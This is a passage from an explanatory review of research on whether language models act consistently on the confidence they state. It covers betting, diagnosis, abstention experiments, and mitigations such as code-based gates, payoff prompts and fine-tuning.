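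A model might reasonably move its forecast towards the market's probability after seeing it. That would make its bet smaller but wouldn't change the side, because a forecast that moves from 70% towards a market probability of 50% is still above 50%. A simple mistake could explain some of the wrong bets. If a model's forecast is 70% and the market's is 80%, the right bet is "no", because "yes" is too expensive, but a model that bets on the more likely outcome would choose "yes". Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, but that check can't detect this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

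In another experiment, models answered trivia questions with a search tool that was described as reliable and that they were told to use only when unsure. Models tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate for most and close to zero for some. Across all the experiments, the average correlation between how well calibrated a model was and how consistently it acted on its confidence was only 0.17. That figure is rough because it comes from seven models, but it gives no reason to expect that a better-calibrated model will act on its confidence.

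Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, tested whether models act on the probabilities they state, without needing to know how a model weighs the possible outcomes. They described patients to four model versions and asked each for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the choice depends only on the stated probability, then among patients given the same probability, whether a patient is actually ill should not help predict the choice.

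Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.30, and 30 of them are ill:

| | Patients | Diagnosed with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 30 | 20 |
| Healthy | 70 | 14 |

The model diagnoses illness in 67% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. No weighting of false diagnoses against missed ones can explain this difference if the model acts on a 30% probability of illness for every patient. Its choices must depend on information that isn't reflected in the 30% figure.

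All 16 combinations of four model versions and four medical tasks failed this test, by margins that ranged from negligible to substantial. Adding the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's choice by up to 23%, but by less than 5% in half of the combinations. When a model chose between diagnosing a disease and ruling it out, a higher stated probability almost always made a diagnosis more likely, as it should. The stated probabilities were therefore a rough guide to the models' choices but did not fully explain them.

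Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They offered models a series of nine programming jobs. Each job paid $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it failed. Before each job, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Nearly all decisions were consistent with accepting jobs above a certain stated chance and declining those below it.

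The decisions were often poor because the stated chances were too high. The models were unable to complete half of the jobs, but their average stated chance of success stayed above 50% even after eight rounds of feedback. Some models still learned to make money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its stated chances only a little, but it cut the share of jobs it accepted to about half.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems that models act on their stated probabilities. Barkan and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the decisions, so a model that accepts nearly every job fits a very low threshold almost perfectly, whatever probabilities it states. Each model also wrote its decision right after its probability in the same reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations to avoid this. Barkan and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed,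 so their experiment can't show whether a model would move its threshold if the payoffs changed. The models Wang and colleagues tested failed to do so.

### Belief, costs or training?

The gap between the probabilities a model states and the way it acts has three common explanations. The stated probability may differ from the model's belief, meaning the probability that would account for its choices. The model may act as if its options had downsides that nobody has stated. Or training may have rewarded it for committing to an answer.

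Yamin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's stated probability isn't its belief, because their test rules out differences in costs as the explanation. But the test doesn't show that the model has a precise hidden probability. When they repeated the same request, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If each number is a noisy reading of a stable belief, the true diagnosis will help predict the choice even if the model isn't withholding anything. Costs that vary with a patient's details could also play a part. Adjusting for those details usually made the effect smaller, but it remained significant in 12 of the 16 combinations. Pal and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers matched the models' behaviour better than verbalized confidence did, although the two were about equally well calibrated.

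The main evidence for unstated costs is the experiment in which every model could read the accuracy in the prompt. The models' switching points still ranged from 53% to over 100%, so different beliefs about accuracy are unlikely to explain all of the variation, though they could explain some of it because a model might distrust the stated accuracy. The experiment with programming jobs also supports this explanation, since all the models in it behaved as if losing a dollar mattered more than winning one.

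An unstated penalty for abstaining doesn't plausibly explain why Wang and colleagues found so little response to the announced penalty for wrong answers. With a confidence of 0.51 and a penalty of 100, answering has an expected score of about −48. For answering to be the better choice, abstaining would have to count as a loss of more than 48 points, in a test where a right answer earns 1. A simpler explanation is that the announced penalty has little influence on the choice.

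Training could explain why agents answer even when they state low confidence. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so answering never scores lower than abstaining. A model trained this way would learn to answer regardless of its confidence. It would then act as if abstaining carried a penalty, so this explanation is compatible with the one based on unstated penalties.

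But a general push towards commitment can't be the whole explanation, because some models escalate far too often, and Aggarwal found several that never committed at all. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, give only one credit for abstaining, and compare what they choose at the same stated confidence. None of these experiments does that, so it is plausible but unproven that training plays a role.

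### Moving the choice into code

The explanation matters less if code applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence, because that confidence then determines the action.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, using code to apply the best policy for answering or abstaining improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. But when the penalty for wrong answers was 10 or more, all ten scores stayed below zero, so abstaining from every question would have been better. The models were so overconfident that the policy accepted too many wrong answers. On graduate-level science questions, where GPT-5-mini was much better calibrated, the same policy raised its score from −0.18 to 0.01.

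Underconfidence can also lower scores. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano was right about 97% of the time, but its average confidence was 81%. Applying the rule made it abstain on questions it would have got right, and its average score over all penalties fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425. A gate in code makes an agent act on its stated confidence, but that confidence may still need recalibration.

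A stated probability can help an agent decide whether to act even if it doesn't predict the outcome. The probabilities in Aggarwal's experiment couldn't predict prices, but most of them were close to 50%. A rule that blocked every forecast less than 15 points from 50% would have stopped about 86% of the commitments.

Code that ignores the model's own choice can also lose information. In the table of 100 patients, a gate that uses only the stated probability of 0.30 has to treat every patient the same, although the model's choices partly separate the ill from the healthy. A developer could record both the probability and the model's preferred action, then check on labelled cases whether the two together predict outcomes better than the probability alone.

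A gate in code also covers only the branches the developer has foreseen. An agent that writes its own plan makes many small decisions between gates, such as whether to trust a search result or read another file. The developer still depends on the model's judgment for these decisions.

### Announcing the payoffs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, let the model decide whether to answer but tried to improve that decision through the prompt. They told the model it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked it to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, the share of questions about obscure facts that GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

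A reward for abstaining had much more influence than a penalty for errors. The table compares payoffs in a version without the five principles. The payoffs determine the required confidence.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.014 | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.994 | 42.5% |
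| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never worth answering | 28.5% |

A penalty of 100 for a wrong answer should have made the model answer only when it was almost certain, but the error rate stayed about the same. A reward of 40 for abstaining made it abstain more often, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions it was able to get right, even though answering could never earn more than 1 point. A developer can use payoffs to make a model more cautious, but has to find the right values by trial, because the model can't be relied on to apply the threshold they imply.

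When GPT-5 mini wasn't asked for its confidence, it answered only 25% of the questions and was worse at choosing which ones to skip. So stating a confidence can help the model decide, even if the decision doesn't follow strictly from the stated number.

Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with a gate outside the model that used verbalized confidence and let the same share of answers through. The gate did better for GPT-5 mini, with 32.3% of answers wrong against 35.5% for the prompt. The prompt did slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (32.2% against 33.0%) and clearly better for the old Llama 3 8B (51.5% against 57.1%). For models that already state a usable confidence, the prompt therefore offers little improvement over the gate, which takes only a few lines of code.

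### Training the model to choose

Training can teach a model the rule itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the same cost calculation as for the refund gate, with the accuracy taken from the prompt.

The trained model made the right choice in nearly every test, including on film recommendations, which were not part of its training. When the prompt omitted the accuracy, only about 84% of its choices were right. The model had learned to use a probability it was given, but not to estimate one itself. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. When a mistake cost four times as much as a review, so that the exact accuracy mattered most, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

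Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognize questions that nobody can answer. The training set had 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with an impressive but useless panel of figures. Aggarwal paired these with cases in which the panel did determine the answer, so the model couldn't learn to decline whenever it saw a panel.

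On the original 40 stock questions, the trained model never committed at any level of evidence, though with only 40 cases the true commitment rate could be as high as about 9%. The model still answered every question that the panel could settle. When the prompt showed two prices, the model asked for a web search instead of declining in 27 of the 40 cases, although no search can reveal a future price.

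The skill carried over to cryptocurrency, sport and weather in six independent training runs, but it depended on the format of the reply. When the format left no room for reasoning, the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, and in one run it no longer declined unpredictable questions more often than answerable ones. A variant trained on 516 cases did worse. One of its four runs committed to a forecast on all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather, with probabilities averaging 18.5 points from 50%. A developer who trains a gate into a model therefore has to retest it in every reply format the agent uses.

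The training also made the model's probabilities less reliable. Every training example that gave an answer stated a probability of either 90% or 10%. In the format without reasoning, the trained model's confidence in its answers to answerable questions averaged 84%, but only 57% of those answers were right. The model had become better at deciding when to answer, but its confidence was no longer safe to use in any other gate.
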